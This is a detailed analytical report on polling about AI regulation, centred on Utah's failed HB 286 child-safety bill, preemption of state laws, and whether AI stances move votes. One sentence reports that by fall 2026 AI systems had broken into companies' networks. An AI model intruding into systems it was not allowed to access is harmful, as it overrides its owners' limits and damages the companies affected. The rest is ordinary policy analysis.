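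The 71% figure needs a different correction. Irwin wrote that 71% of Utah voters "worry the state will not adequately regulate AI." According to the release, they are "more concerned" about this, so they were comparing it with another worry, presumably that Utah would regulate too much. The 71% could therefore include people who were only slightly worried about either. The pollsters also brought in children again, since the release describes the worry as too little regulation "potentially harming children and consumers."

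Even so, the 71% is probably a better guide to opinion than the 90%, because it comes from a question that gave voters an alternative, and sponsors usually publicize their highest number. In the same survey, 78% wanted lawmakers to prioritize AI safety bills.

Encode and the Secure AI Project used polling in a similar way in Tennessee. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), a group they run there promoted a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for its preferred bill. The polls may still be accurate, since a lobbying group needs legislators to believe its numbers, and the sponsor of the Utah poll hired a respected Republican firm. But the sponsor had no reason to pay for a question that tested the best arguments against its own bill.

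### Whom Utahns hold responsible

*Utah & AI* (Monson, 2026), by the executive director of the Sutherland Institute, reports on an online survey that Y2 Analytics conducted between January 27 and February 9, 2026. The firm drew 1,147 Utah voters at random from an existing panel and the state's voter file, more than twice as many Utahns as IFS interviewed. The margin of error was ±2.9 points.

Sutherland asked voters who should be most and least responsible for children's safety with AI. Parents came first by a wide margin, followed by tech companies and schools, with the state and federal governments last. When Sutherland asked about five specific duties, most voters gave parents primary responsibility for four, including monitoring children's use of AI and keeping them away from harmful content. Voters assigned the fifth, protecting children's data and privacy, mainly to tech companies.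 For every duty, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name parents.

Monson concluded in Utah Policy's *Utahns embrace AI, parental responsibility and child safety* that voters do not see child safety "as a problem the government should solve for them." He advised lawmakers against using "the blunt instrument of law" on complex technological problems.

His own survey only partly supports that advice. Between 73% and 87% of voters favored some regulation of AI in every area of life he asked about except family life. He thought respondents might have misunderstood the question about family life. Majorities wanted heavy regulation of AI in education and government. Voters who say that parents are responsible for children's safety may still want the law to make products safer.

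Sutherland's ranking also fits HB 286 better than Monson implies. The bill imposed duties only on tech companies, which voters ranked second, and not on parents or schools. Parents in the survey were more likely than the average voter to hold companies responsible for harmful content, and less likely to hold parents responsible. Monson's recommendation that the law set general guidelines and leave companies some autonomy is fairly close to what Fiefia proposed.

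However, the survey weakens one argument for the bill. Republicans could oppose HB 286 by saying that parents should protect children, and most of their voters would agree with that. No one asked whether this argument would have changed voters' minds about the bill.

### How much the wording adds

Polling in California gives some idea of how much a one-sided question can inflate support. In 2024 the state was debating SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The *California Likely Voter Survey*, a poll memo, reported that 77% of likely voters supported a proposal for AI safety regulation.

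The AI Policy Institute then wrote a poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI and who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They described the bill's requirements and presented both sides' arguments. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one, according to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. That is about 71% of those who took a side. The bill remained popular when an opponent helped write the wording, but by a smaller margin.

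The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Even so, the researchers concluded that the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation. The survey ran from July 30 to August 7, 2025, and covered matters such as hiring and health care, not children.

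In July 2026, a MassINC Polling Group poll sponsored by Anthropic found that 75% of Massachusetts voters supported regulations that would require major developers to create safety frameworks and would set up a commission to consider further rules, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Support in Utah was 15 points higher, probably because the pollsters there asked about protecting children. Utah is much more conservative than Massachusetts, so it seems unlikely that its voters are really that much keener on this kind of law.

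Support for HB 286 itself was therefore probably closer to 70% than to 90%. Utah's own 71%, the roughly 70% who wanted penalties for the gravest harms, and the jointly written California poll all suggest about that level, though each measured something slightly different. Even 70% is a large majority, and in Utah it must include many Trump voters. If the sponsors' wording added about 20 points, it made a popular idea look nearly unanimous, which matters if legislators believed that almost none of their voters would object to the bill.

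The polls cannot show how many of those supporters would have changed their minds once the White House opposed the bill, because IFS, Public Opinion Strategies and Y2 Analytics had all finished interviewing Utahns by February 9, three days before the date on the memo. Some Republicans who liked the idea of safety plans in January might have turned against it on learning that Trump's staff wanted the bill to fail, and others might have resented the interference. The closest test in Utah was a question about Trump's December order against state AI laws, and 61% of voters opposed the order.

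## Polls on whether states or Washington should make the rules

The 61% of Utah voters who opposed Trump's December order were objecting to federal interference with state laws, which is not quite the same as wanting AI regulated. The White House could accept that voters want rules for AI and still argue that Congress should write them, and many voters would agree. In polls, most voters say Congress should not block state AI laws, but far more want Washington in charge than want the states in charge.

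### Blocking state laws

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and YouGov asked directly about preemption twice in 2025, each time while Congress was considering it. In June, they asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years. IFS's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports that 55% were against it, 18% were in favor and 27% were unsure. In November, they asked about "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block state regulation, and 57% were against, 19% in favor and 24% unsure, according to IFS's *Poll*.

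Trump voters were less certain. In November, 43% of them opposed the provision, 25% supported it and 32% didn't know. IFS advertised "majorities across parties," but only a plurality of Trump voters in its poll opposed the provision.

Republicans were somewhat firmer in May 2025, when Echelon Insights asked about putting the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. They opposed it by 50% to 31%, and 59% of all voters opposed it, according to Common Sense Media. When the question said that a ban could roll back protections for kids and teens, 68% of Republicans agreed that Congress should leave states free to regulate. That wording included a reason to agree, so the 18-point difference does not cleanly measure the effect of mentioning children. Even more Republicans, 78%, agreed with a statement that AI brings risks and that states should not be kept on the sidelines for a decade,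 which did not mention children. Preemption is evidently harder to defend to Republicans once they hear about its possible downsides, whether or not those involve children.

Each of the direct questions about preemption also gave people an extra reason to say no. Someone might dislike a ten-year ban but accept a shorter one, or dislike seeing AI policy in a military bill. On November 26, 2025, YouGov (2025) left out such details and asked 14,928 adults whether they would support the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. If YouGov listed the five answers in the usual order, from strong support to strong opposition and then "not sure," 34% were in favor, 36% against and 30% unsure. With a sample that large, chance cannot explain the gap between 36% and the 57% that IFS found the same month. Some of the gap may come from interviewing all adults and not only voters,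 but the wording probably matters more. If so, few people like preemption in the forms Congress tried, but the public is otherwise undecided about it.

In a December survey, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) found that 63% of Utah's Republicans and 68% of its Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. The gap between the parties is too small to mean much in a sample of about 500. The Republican majority is more reliable, and it is notable because the state's Republican leaders let HB 286 die about three months later. However, people can support a state's right to regulate AI without wanting the state to use it. The question was also friendlier to states because IFS did not ask these voters to weigh that right against a national law.

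### Choosing who should lead

Several pollsters did ask people to choose:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead" on regulating AI. It began interviewing on February 17, 2026, two days after Axios reported the memo, and finished on March 20.
- Politico's *Poll*, published in May 2026, reports on who Trump and Harris voters thought should set the rules.
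- TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had Morning Consult ask 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 whether they preferred "a single national development policy" on AI or "50 individual states mandating their own." Voters had to pick one, according to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025).
- Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, and offered Congress and the president as separate answers, alongside the states and the industry itself.

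| Survey | Who answered | Washington | States | Other answers or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | All adults | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Annenberg | Republicans | 48% | 15% | 37% |
| Politico | Trump voters | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| Politico | Harris voters | 51% | 27% | 22% |
| TechNet | Registered voters | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Fox News | Registered voters | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 26% | 39%, including 28% for the industry |

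Annenberg's question is the most neutral of these, and Republicans who took a side chose Washington by about three to one. That result is the best polling evidence for the White House. It also weakens the idea that Republican voters must have resented the memo because they believe in states' rights. But more than a third of Republicans had no view, which suggests that many had not thought about the issue.

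The Fox News result looks like a three-way tie between the industry, the states and Congress, and an opponent of preemption could fairly say that the states came out slightly ahead of Congress. They did so only because Fox News listed Congress and the president as separate choices. The poll also shows that few voters want the president to decide, which is less comfortable for the White House. TechNet found the same thing when it asked where decisions on AI laws should come from. Congress got 49%, the president 17% and someone else 14%.

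TechNet's finding that 71% preferred a national policy needs more caution than the other results. Its question contrasted one policy with fifty, which makes the states sound chaotic, and did not mention that a national policy might cancel laws already in force. Morning Consult then gave the same voters a series of arguments for a national standard. They heard that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills, that start-ups would struggle to keep up with fifty sets of laws, and that fragmented rules would help China. Only one question presented the opposing argument that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. When Morning Consult repeated the original question at the end, 75% preferred a national policy. The four-point gain suggests that most of these supporters already favored a single standard before hearing the arguments.

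TechNet also overstated one of its results. It wrote in its summary that Americans think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the statement 68% agreed with was about "national security standards," which few people would want local governments to set.

Voters can prefer federal rules and still doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in its ability to do so properly, though 57% of MAGA supporters were confident. In a December 2025 Morning Consult poll for a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, 36% of voters trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 55% trusted it little or not at all (Tech Oversight, 2026). Utah's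 Republicans may be warier of Washington than Republicans elsewhere on children's safety. The Sutherland Institute (2026) found them less likely than the state's Democrats to expect the federal government to take responsibility for children's safety with AI.

### How voters can hold both views

Voters who wanted Congress to lead on AI could reasonably have wanted to keep state laws until a federal one passed. Congress had not passed a general AI law when pollsters asked these questions, so blocking state laws would have left many voters with no rules at all.

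Even after a federal law passed, voters might want both state and federal rules. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. HB 286 could have survived under a floor but not under a ceiling. The polling phrase "take the lead" could mean either. Campaigners care about the difference. In June 2026, Tech Oversight attacked a preemption bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling" at the expense of child-safety laws. None of the poll questions that favored Washington explained this distinction to voters.

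When pollsters allowed people to choose both levels of government, most did. In the Echelon Insights survey for Common Sense Media, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In a poll by TechNet, whose members wanted a national standard, 70% agreed that national standards matter for companies operating in several states and could still leave each state room to address its own residents' concerns. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that let voters assign a great deal of responsibility to more than one body, 54% assigned it to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

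In the Echelon survey, 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate and 59% opposed the ten-year ban, so at least 32% (73 + 59 − 100) must have held both views, and the true figure is probably much higher. The same calculation is little help with Trump voters, 59% of whom preferred federal rules in one poll and 43% of whom opposed preemption in another. Those figures add up to only 102%, so nearly all the Trump voters who opposed preemption could be people who did not choose Washington. Some Trump voters surely hold both opinions, but these polls are not enough to determine how many.

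TechNet's agreement question also resembles the distinction Kirk Cullimore drew in Utah between states regulating particular uses of AI and states regulating how companies develop it. All of TechNet's main questions were about "development." A voter could want one national policy on training powerful models and still expect Utah to deal with chatbots that harm its children. HB 286 addressed both development and use, so the bill's supporters and opponents could each claim that such a voter agreed with them.

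### How much regulation Trump voters want

Few Trump voters want AI to have no rules at all. In Politico's May survey, only 13% wanted Washington to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Politico that most Republican voters did not accept that having no rules would be best. Balara reported that 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

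Republicans may also be growing less satisfied with how much the government has done to regulate AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share who said it had done too little rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in June and July. Each survey included about 500 Republicans, so the rise could be due to chance. Stronger evidence is that few Republicans thought the government had done too much, 7% in the spring and 9% in the summer. In the summer survey, 57% of Republicans also expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years, and 14% expected a positive one.

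By the fall, when AI systems had broken into companies' networks and even industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, pollsters were finding much the same thing:

- In mid-September, 64% of likely voters said the government needs to regulate AI and 26% preferred to leave it to the free market, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. The first figure had been 61% in March.
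- A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to a Taiwanese outlet's account, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

These polls came months after HB 286 died, so they cannot show how voters felt about the memo. They also measured how much regulation people want, not which government should provide it. However, *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation in states and House districts with competitive elections, found broad agreement between the parties that Washington should play an active role.

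The administration's most effective reply is probably that slowing AI development would let China get ahead. A September survey for Politico found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. Earlier, in May, Politico found that 54% of Trump voters who did not identify with MAGA preferred AI to be safe and well regulated even if China then moved faster, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%. Neither question mentioned children, and the argument about China has little force against a rule on how chatbots treat minors.

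Republicans who want more regulation also don't necessarily blame Trump for the lack of it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, but 商傳媒 reported that only a third of Republicans agreed, little more than half the share who wanted stricter rules. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have regulated AI worse than Trump, and 8% said better. Still, of the eight subjects in that set of questions, AI had the smallest share of Republicans saying Harris would have done worse, compared with 85% on immigration.

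### Which White House position is exposed

Voters clearly reject having neither state nor federal rules. The White House never described its policy that way, but in February it told Utah to give up HB 286 when Congress had passed nothing to replace it. A Utahn who wanted Washington to protect children from chatbots would have had as much reason to object as one who wanted the state to do it. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high teacher in Sunset, Utah, complained in October about the lack of rules, not about states' rights. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes her as saying of Trump's policy that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want," and reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

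A national standard that protects children would be much easier to defend. It would satisfy the plurality of Republicans who want Washington to lead, and it would address the objection, shared by 68% of Republicans in the Echelon survey, that preemption could weaken protections for children. The White House moved closer to this position in March with a framework that combined child protection with preemption of certain state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. But 商傳媒 reported in October that Congress had not passed any AI regulation and was not expected to make progress until after the midterms. Voters who support a national standard in principle might also reject one that was weaker than the state law it replaced, and the questions about a national standard did not cover that case.

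## Evidence on whether a candidate's AI stance changes votes

Voters who dislike the White House's position on AI rules won't necessarily vote against Republicans because of it. Even a view that 90% of people share changes few votes if they care more about other things, or if the candidates on their ballot already agree with them. Suppose that 90 of every 100 Trump voters want Congress to protect children from AI, but only two of those 90 treat AI as a main concern when they vote. A Republican who opposed such protections might lose two votes, and one who promised to protect children in some other way might lose none.

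Pollsters have asked voters to rank issues, which shows roughly how many people might base their vote on AI, and have also asked how voters would react to candidates with particular AI policies.

### How much weight voters give AI

In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, slides from the Democratic analyst David Shor's polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in early 2026 but had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, it had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. Its lead over gas prices probably didn't last, because fuel costs rose during the war with Iran.

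Few voters pick AI when they can choose only one or two issues. On February 17–19, days after Axios reported the White House memo, RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 29% and immigration second with 17%, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026). AI was not among the listed answers, which included climate at just 1%, though a few people may have named it among the 6% of "other" replies. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) gave 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts a list of issues that included AI. Only 1% made it their top priority for Congress and 2% put it first or second, compared with 30% for inflation.

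In an October AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But respondents could name many issues, and 85% named the economy, so the poll doesn't show that the share naming AI rose from 2% in May to 35%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's October survey. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

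Voters express far more concern about AI when pollsters ask about it on its own. In May, Fox News found that 40% of voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 91% of adults called AI guardrails important. These answers may be sincere, but a voter can call AI urgent without ranking it above grocery prices. The short lists of priorities are a better guide to votes, though they may still understate the issue a little, because someone who doesn't think of AI when asked for a priority could react strongly to an advertisement about a particular child.

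Rankings of AI's importance are also weak evidence of concern about children specifically. Parents in the December IFS survey worried more about health, crime and schools. In Blue Rose's March surveys, 79% of people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, so some of the rise in AI's importance may have been unrelated to chatbots and minors.

Senior congressional staff also did not expect AI to decide many votes. In April 2026, only 6% of them, and 5% of the Republicans, put AI and data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). A White House that shared this view would have seen little electoral danger in opposing a state AI bill.

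Data center construction was the AI issue that came closest to affecting votes. A Pew Research Center survey, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials supporting data centers in their area, while 8% liked it. Among Republicans, the split was 44% to 14%. In November, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). On election night, CBS News (2026) reported that opponents of local data centers mostly backed Democrats, including in Ohio's Senate race. But Democrats were already more likely to dislike data centers, so this doesn't show that the issue changed many votes. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, and a memo to Utah's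 legislature is much easier for voters to ignore than a nearby data center.

### The Institute for Family Studies experiment

Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect on votes more directly. As part of the IFS survey in December 2025, they ran an experiment with almost 6,200 voters. They told each person about either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in that person's district in 2026, choosing the party at random. They also randomly gave the candidate one of three positions:

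- support for laws making AI companies liable for harms to children
- support for laws limiting state regulation of AI
- support for faster permits for power generation for AI data centers

Each respondent therefore saw one of six combinations and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Toscano and Stone calculated a net score by subtracting the share who were less likely from the share who were more likely. For example, if 40% were more likely and 20% less likely, the net score would be +20.

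Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, among both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, while Democrats strongly opposed them. Toscano and Stone sorted the states into three groups by Trump's share of the 2024 vote: 17 red, 17 purple, and 16 blue plus Washington, D.C. In the red states, voters of both parties reacted badly to Republican candidates who supported preemption. Republicans in the purple states did not punish such candidates, and Republicans in the blue states favored them.

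This is the best evidence for the argument that opposing state AI laws could hurt Republicans, and it suggests that the risk extends to states like Utah. The researchers assigned the positions at random, so the people who heard about liability should have been much like those who heard about preemption, and the difference in their reactions can be attributed to the positions. But the experiment does not show whether either position would win or lose votes compared with saying nothing about AI, because every group saw a candidate with an AI position. It also relied on people to predict their own behavior. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that such reports "should be taken with a grain of salt," although they also call their results "genuine causal estimates."

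People who say they are "more likely" to support a candidate may already have planned to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who would regulate AI companies, but most of them would presumably have voted Republican anyway. The party gains votes only from those who would otherwise have stayed home or voted for someone else. Toscano and Stone write that these "base" voters are the most active in midterms, so relatively few of them need another reason to turn out.

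The state results are also much less precise than you might expect from a survey of 6,200 people. The sample is split into 36 groups by two candidate parties, three positions, three groups of states and two camps of voters, which leaves about 170 people in each if the groups are equal in size. The margin of error for a net score is 1.96 × √((m + l − (m − l)²) ÷ n), where m is the share more likely to support the candidate, l is the share less likely, and n is the number of people. The lower margins in this table are for a group in which 30% are more likely and 30% less likely, and the higher ones are for a group in which everyone picks a side and the split is even.

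| Result | Approximate number of people | Margin of error on the net score |
|---|---|---|
| One position, all voters | 2,070 | ±3 to 4 points |
| One position, one party's candidate, all voters | 1,030 | ±5 to 6 points |
| The same, for one camp of voters in one group of states | 170 | ±12 to 15 points |
| One position, all voters in Utah | 170 | ±12 to 15 points |
| One position, Republican candidate, Republican-leaning voters in Utah | 50 | ±21 to 28 points |

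The last row assumes that six in ten of the roughly 500 Utahns leaned Republican, and none of the margins allows for weighting.

The national result on liability is therefore solid, but the contrast between red and blue states is less certain. Two groups of 170 people would have to score about 17 to 21 points apart to show a real difference. The blue-state groups were probably smaller than 170, because IFS interviewed extra people in six states, none of them blue. If it interviewed about 500 people in each, the blue states had only about 90 people per group and a margin of ±16 to 21 points.

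Toscano and Stone had expected Trump voters in red states to behave differently, which makes the red-state result more credible than if they had found it by searching through the data. But there are other reasons for caution. Toscano and Stone sorted the states into three groups only after seeing a large gap between Republicans in their six chosen states and Republicans elsewhere. Republican voters' opposition to preemption was especially strong in Louisiana and Michigan, and Michigan is a purple state, where the theory predicts no penalty. Florida, which they describe as red, would also fall into the purple group, since Trump's 56% there was not among his 17 best results. The penalty may be real but have little to do with how red a state is.

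Utah voters were reportedly "slightly" more hostile to AI-friendly candidates than voters nationally. With 170 people hearing about each position, a slight difference is almost no evidence that Utah voters differ from the rest of the country. The Deseret News commentary written for Utah's legislators about how the state's Trump voters felt about such candidates probably relied on even smaller groups.

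The experiment also did not test HB 286 or the memo. Participants did not read about a requirement to publish safety plans or learn that the White House opposed a state's bill. The closest position tested was support for limiting state AI regulation. Knowing where Trump stood could have changed the answers. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 44% of Republicans said they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote for Trump, and some of them might have found a candidate more attractive for siding with the president's staff against HB 286.

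The Institute for Family Studies was less cautious when it publicized the results. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* called "AI accelerationism," the policy of speeding up AI development, "a political loser for Republicans." Toscano and Stone found at most "extremely modest" harm to red-state candidates who supported data centers. They also wrote that no pro-AI position helped elected officials politically, even though Republicans in blue states had favored candidates who supported preemption.

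### The FabrizioWard memo

FabrizioWard, the firm of Tony Fabrizio, chief pollster in all three of Trump's presidential campaigns, made a much bolder prediction. On December 18, 2025, a week after Trump signed the order on state AI laws, it released a memo based on a survey of 1,000 registered voters. More than 80% supported a national law requiring AI companies to take reasonable steps to reduce risks to minors, such as sexual exploitation and self-harm, according to Mediaite's *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026*. Republicans trailed by seven points when voters were asked which party's candidate for Congress they would vote for. FabrizioWard wrote that the party could turn this deficit into a 13-point lead by supporting such protections.

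That is a 20-point change in the margin. Each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so 10% of all voters would have to switch. For example, Democrats also led by seven points, 49% to 42%, in Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026), conducted in August. For Republicans to lead by 13 points, 52% to 39%, one in five Democratic voters would have to change sides over a single policy. Even if the 9% who were undecided all chose the Republicans, the party would lead by only two points, and about one in nine Democratic voters would still have to switch.

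FabrizioWard expected one child-safety policy to move voters far more than much bigger events did. When it released its memo, two polling averages had Democrats ahead by 4.8 and 3.7 points, according to Marcus in *Democrats hold big lead for 2026 midterms, Trump’s former top pollster finds*. In early October 2026, after seven months of war with Iran and with Trump's approval down to 30%, Kiley and colleagues put the Democratic lead at eight points. The polls are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is only three or four points.

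The same Pew survey shows how rarely partisans switch sides. About a quarter of Trump's 2024 voters had an unfavorable view of the Republican Party, and only 12% of them, or about 3% of all Trump voters, planned to vote for a Democrat for the House. More of the disaffected voters were unsure (25%) or preferred some other candidate (14%), and only 36% thought it really mattered who won. If the White House's AI policy lost Republicans votes, it probably did so mostly by giving people already unhappy with the party another reason to stay home.

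FabrizioWard probably got such a large number because pollsters usually test a popular policy by describing it to everyone in the survey, then asking again how they would vote if one party supported it. In a real campaign, many voters would never hear about the policy, and those who did would also hear about inflation and immigration. With more than 80% of voters in favor, Democratic candidates could also support the same law, leaving voters little reason to switch parties over it. Respondents can also usually tell which answer the wording favors.

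It is unclear who paid for the survey, as neither Mediaite nor Marcus names a client. This matters because FabrizioWard also advised Republicans, telling them that they could support national protections or "take the minority view arguing for state-by-state regulations." That advice would have suited any company that wanted to avoid state laws, but it was also close to the administration's own policy.

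FabrizioWard was probably right that few voters want the states in charge, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) supports that result. But the memo offered only two options, and neither fit people who wanted both state and federal rules.

The memo only partly supports the view that the White House blundered in Utah. FabrizioWard, Trump's own pollster, thought Republicans could benefit from protecting children. But the firm warned of "significant electoral damage" to Republicans who stood in the way of national standards, and HB 286 was a state bill. A White House official could have cited the memo as a reason to oppose HB 286 and pass a federal law instead, though Congress had not yet passed one.

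### Tests of AI messages and policies

Blue Rose Research has also tested whether messages about AI change how people say they will vote. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it used survey experiments to estimate how much each of more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos increased support for Democrats. It reports that videos combining AI with economic populism increased support more than videos on any other topic.

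Its sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, with income protected up to $250,000, as well as free health care and secure housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Such a video might have been popular without mentioning AI, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from voters' feelings about the technology. Survey participants also probably watch a video more closely than they would while scrolling on a phone.

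Still, the results suggest that AI could hurt Republicans, and that Democrats would do better to campaign on jobs than on a state transparency bill. Even among Trump voters, 50% told Blue Rose that helping workers who lose jobs to AI should take priority, while 24% preferred incentives for American companies to compete globally. Blue Rose said that conversations about AI focus too much on "policy specifics, timelines, regulation," which voters see as "missing the point." If so, the details of HB 286 would have moved few people, as would a White House memo that mentioned none of them.

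Academic research has so far added little on how AI policy affects votes. In an experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, respondents compared pairs of proposed AI regulations, chose the one they preferred and rated both. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Asking people to weigh several features at once is more realistic than asking whether they like one popular idea. But respondents were choosing between regulations, not candidates, so their answers can't show whether anyone would abandon a party over AI.

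Researchers could adapt the method by asking Utah Republicans to choose between two primary candidates who differed on HB 286, immigration and taxes. They would tell a random half of the respondents about the White House memo opposing the bill. Comparing the two halves would show whether the memo hurt or helped candidates who opposed the bill. IFS, FabrizioWard and Blue Rose did not test anything like this.

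## How Republican officials in Utah and other states responded

Once the White House had called HB 286 unfixable, Republican officials could pass it anyway, drop it quietly, or drop it and complain. No pollster asked voters to make that choice. Utah's legislative leaders dropped the bill. In Nebraska and Tennessee, Republicans cut similar bills down to rules for chatbots after hearing from the White House. Dozens of other Republicans protested, including Utah's governor, but mostly in letters and speeches, which are less politically risky than a vote.

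### How HB 286 died

HB 286 never reached the state Senate, although PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) says it failed there. PRIA (2026), a legislation-tracking service, lists no Senate action on the bill, and the advocacy group Better Utah leaves every Senate stage blank in its bill tracker. The mistake may have come from the memo, which White House officials addressed to the Senate majority leader while the bill was still in the House.

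| Date in 2026 | HB 286 in the Utah House | The White House |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | A committee backs the bill 8–0 | |
| Early February | | Officials privately urge Fiefia to drop it |
| February 5 | The bill reaches the floor, and Majority Leader Casey Snider has it put on hold | |
| February 12 | | Date on the memo |
| March 3 | The bill goes back to the Rules Committee | |
| March 6 | The session ends, and the House files the bill among those not passed | |

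Snider made his motion a week before the date on the memo, so the memo cannot have prompted it, although the public radio station UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo "just days" before the motion. The private calls might have prompted it. Axios reported that the calls took place in the two weeks before February 15, so the first could have come just before the floor debate. But Axios did not report that anyone from the White House had called Snider.

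Putting a bill on hold, which Utah legislators call "circling" it, is also routine. According to PRIA's vote history, the Senate circled another AI bill, HB 276, twice on March 4, lifted the hold both times and passed the bill that same day. HB 286 failed because nobody lifted the hold on it in almost four weeks. The memo came one week into that period, too late to have interrupted the floor debate, but it may well have kept the House from resuming it.

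### Why Utah's leaders let it go

Fiefia's account of the memo became blunter with time. In February he described it as the start of a partnership. In late March he told NPR that the bill never got a vote because the Trump administration had intervened. He said the memo was not a "huge shocker," since he had already been hearing the administration's concerns. He was more diplomatic with the Salt Lake City news outlet KSL, saying in *Utah built a shield against AI harm* that he had meant the bill to "start an important conversation" and would refine it with the industry before the next session. Fiefia had some reason to stress the memo, since a sponsor would rather attribute a bill's failure to the White House than to his own colleagues.

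Mike McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, gave a different reason: the White House's national security concerns. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies doubted that those concerns were the real motive. KUER reported that he told NPR David Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a much greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

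House Speaker Mike Schultz first said he understood the administration's concerns. Near the end of the session, he told the Deseret News that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids" and into "troubling" areas that lawmakers needed more time to work through.

Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore was the most consistent. After Trump signed the executive order in December, Cullimore said it would not interfere with Utah's plans to govern how AI interacts with consumers, according to Cabrera (2025), in *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations*. He was already separating the use of AI, which he thought Utah should regulate, from its development, and he later objected to HB 286 on the same grounds. Cabrera reported in February that Republican leaders also worried that rules on development would drive companies abroad in search of laxer laws. Even Governor Spencer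 Cox's administration was divided over the bill's approach. Margaret Busse, whose department oversees the state's AI policy office, told a Sutherland Institute panel that the state's role was to regulate how companies deploy AI, not how they develop the underlying technology.

These objections were probably sincere, but they don't fully explain what happened. Eight committee members had backed the bill and none had voted against it. Schultz's reported objections all came after the memo, and the first was about the administration's concerns. Most likely, Utah's leaders had doubts about regulating frontier developers, and the memo gave them a strong reason not to resolve those doubts by amending the bill. It is less clear that a memo could have stopped a bill they really wanted.

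### HB 438 and the AI bills that passed

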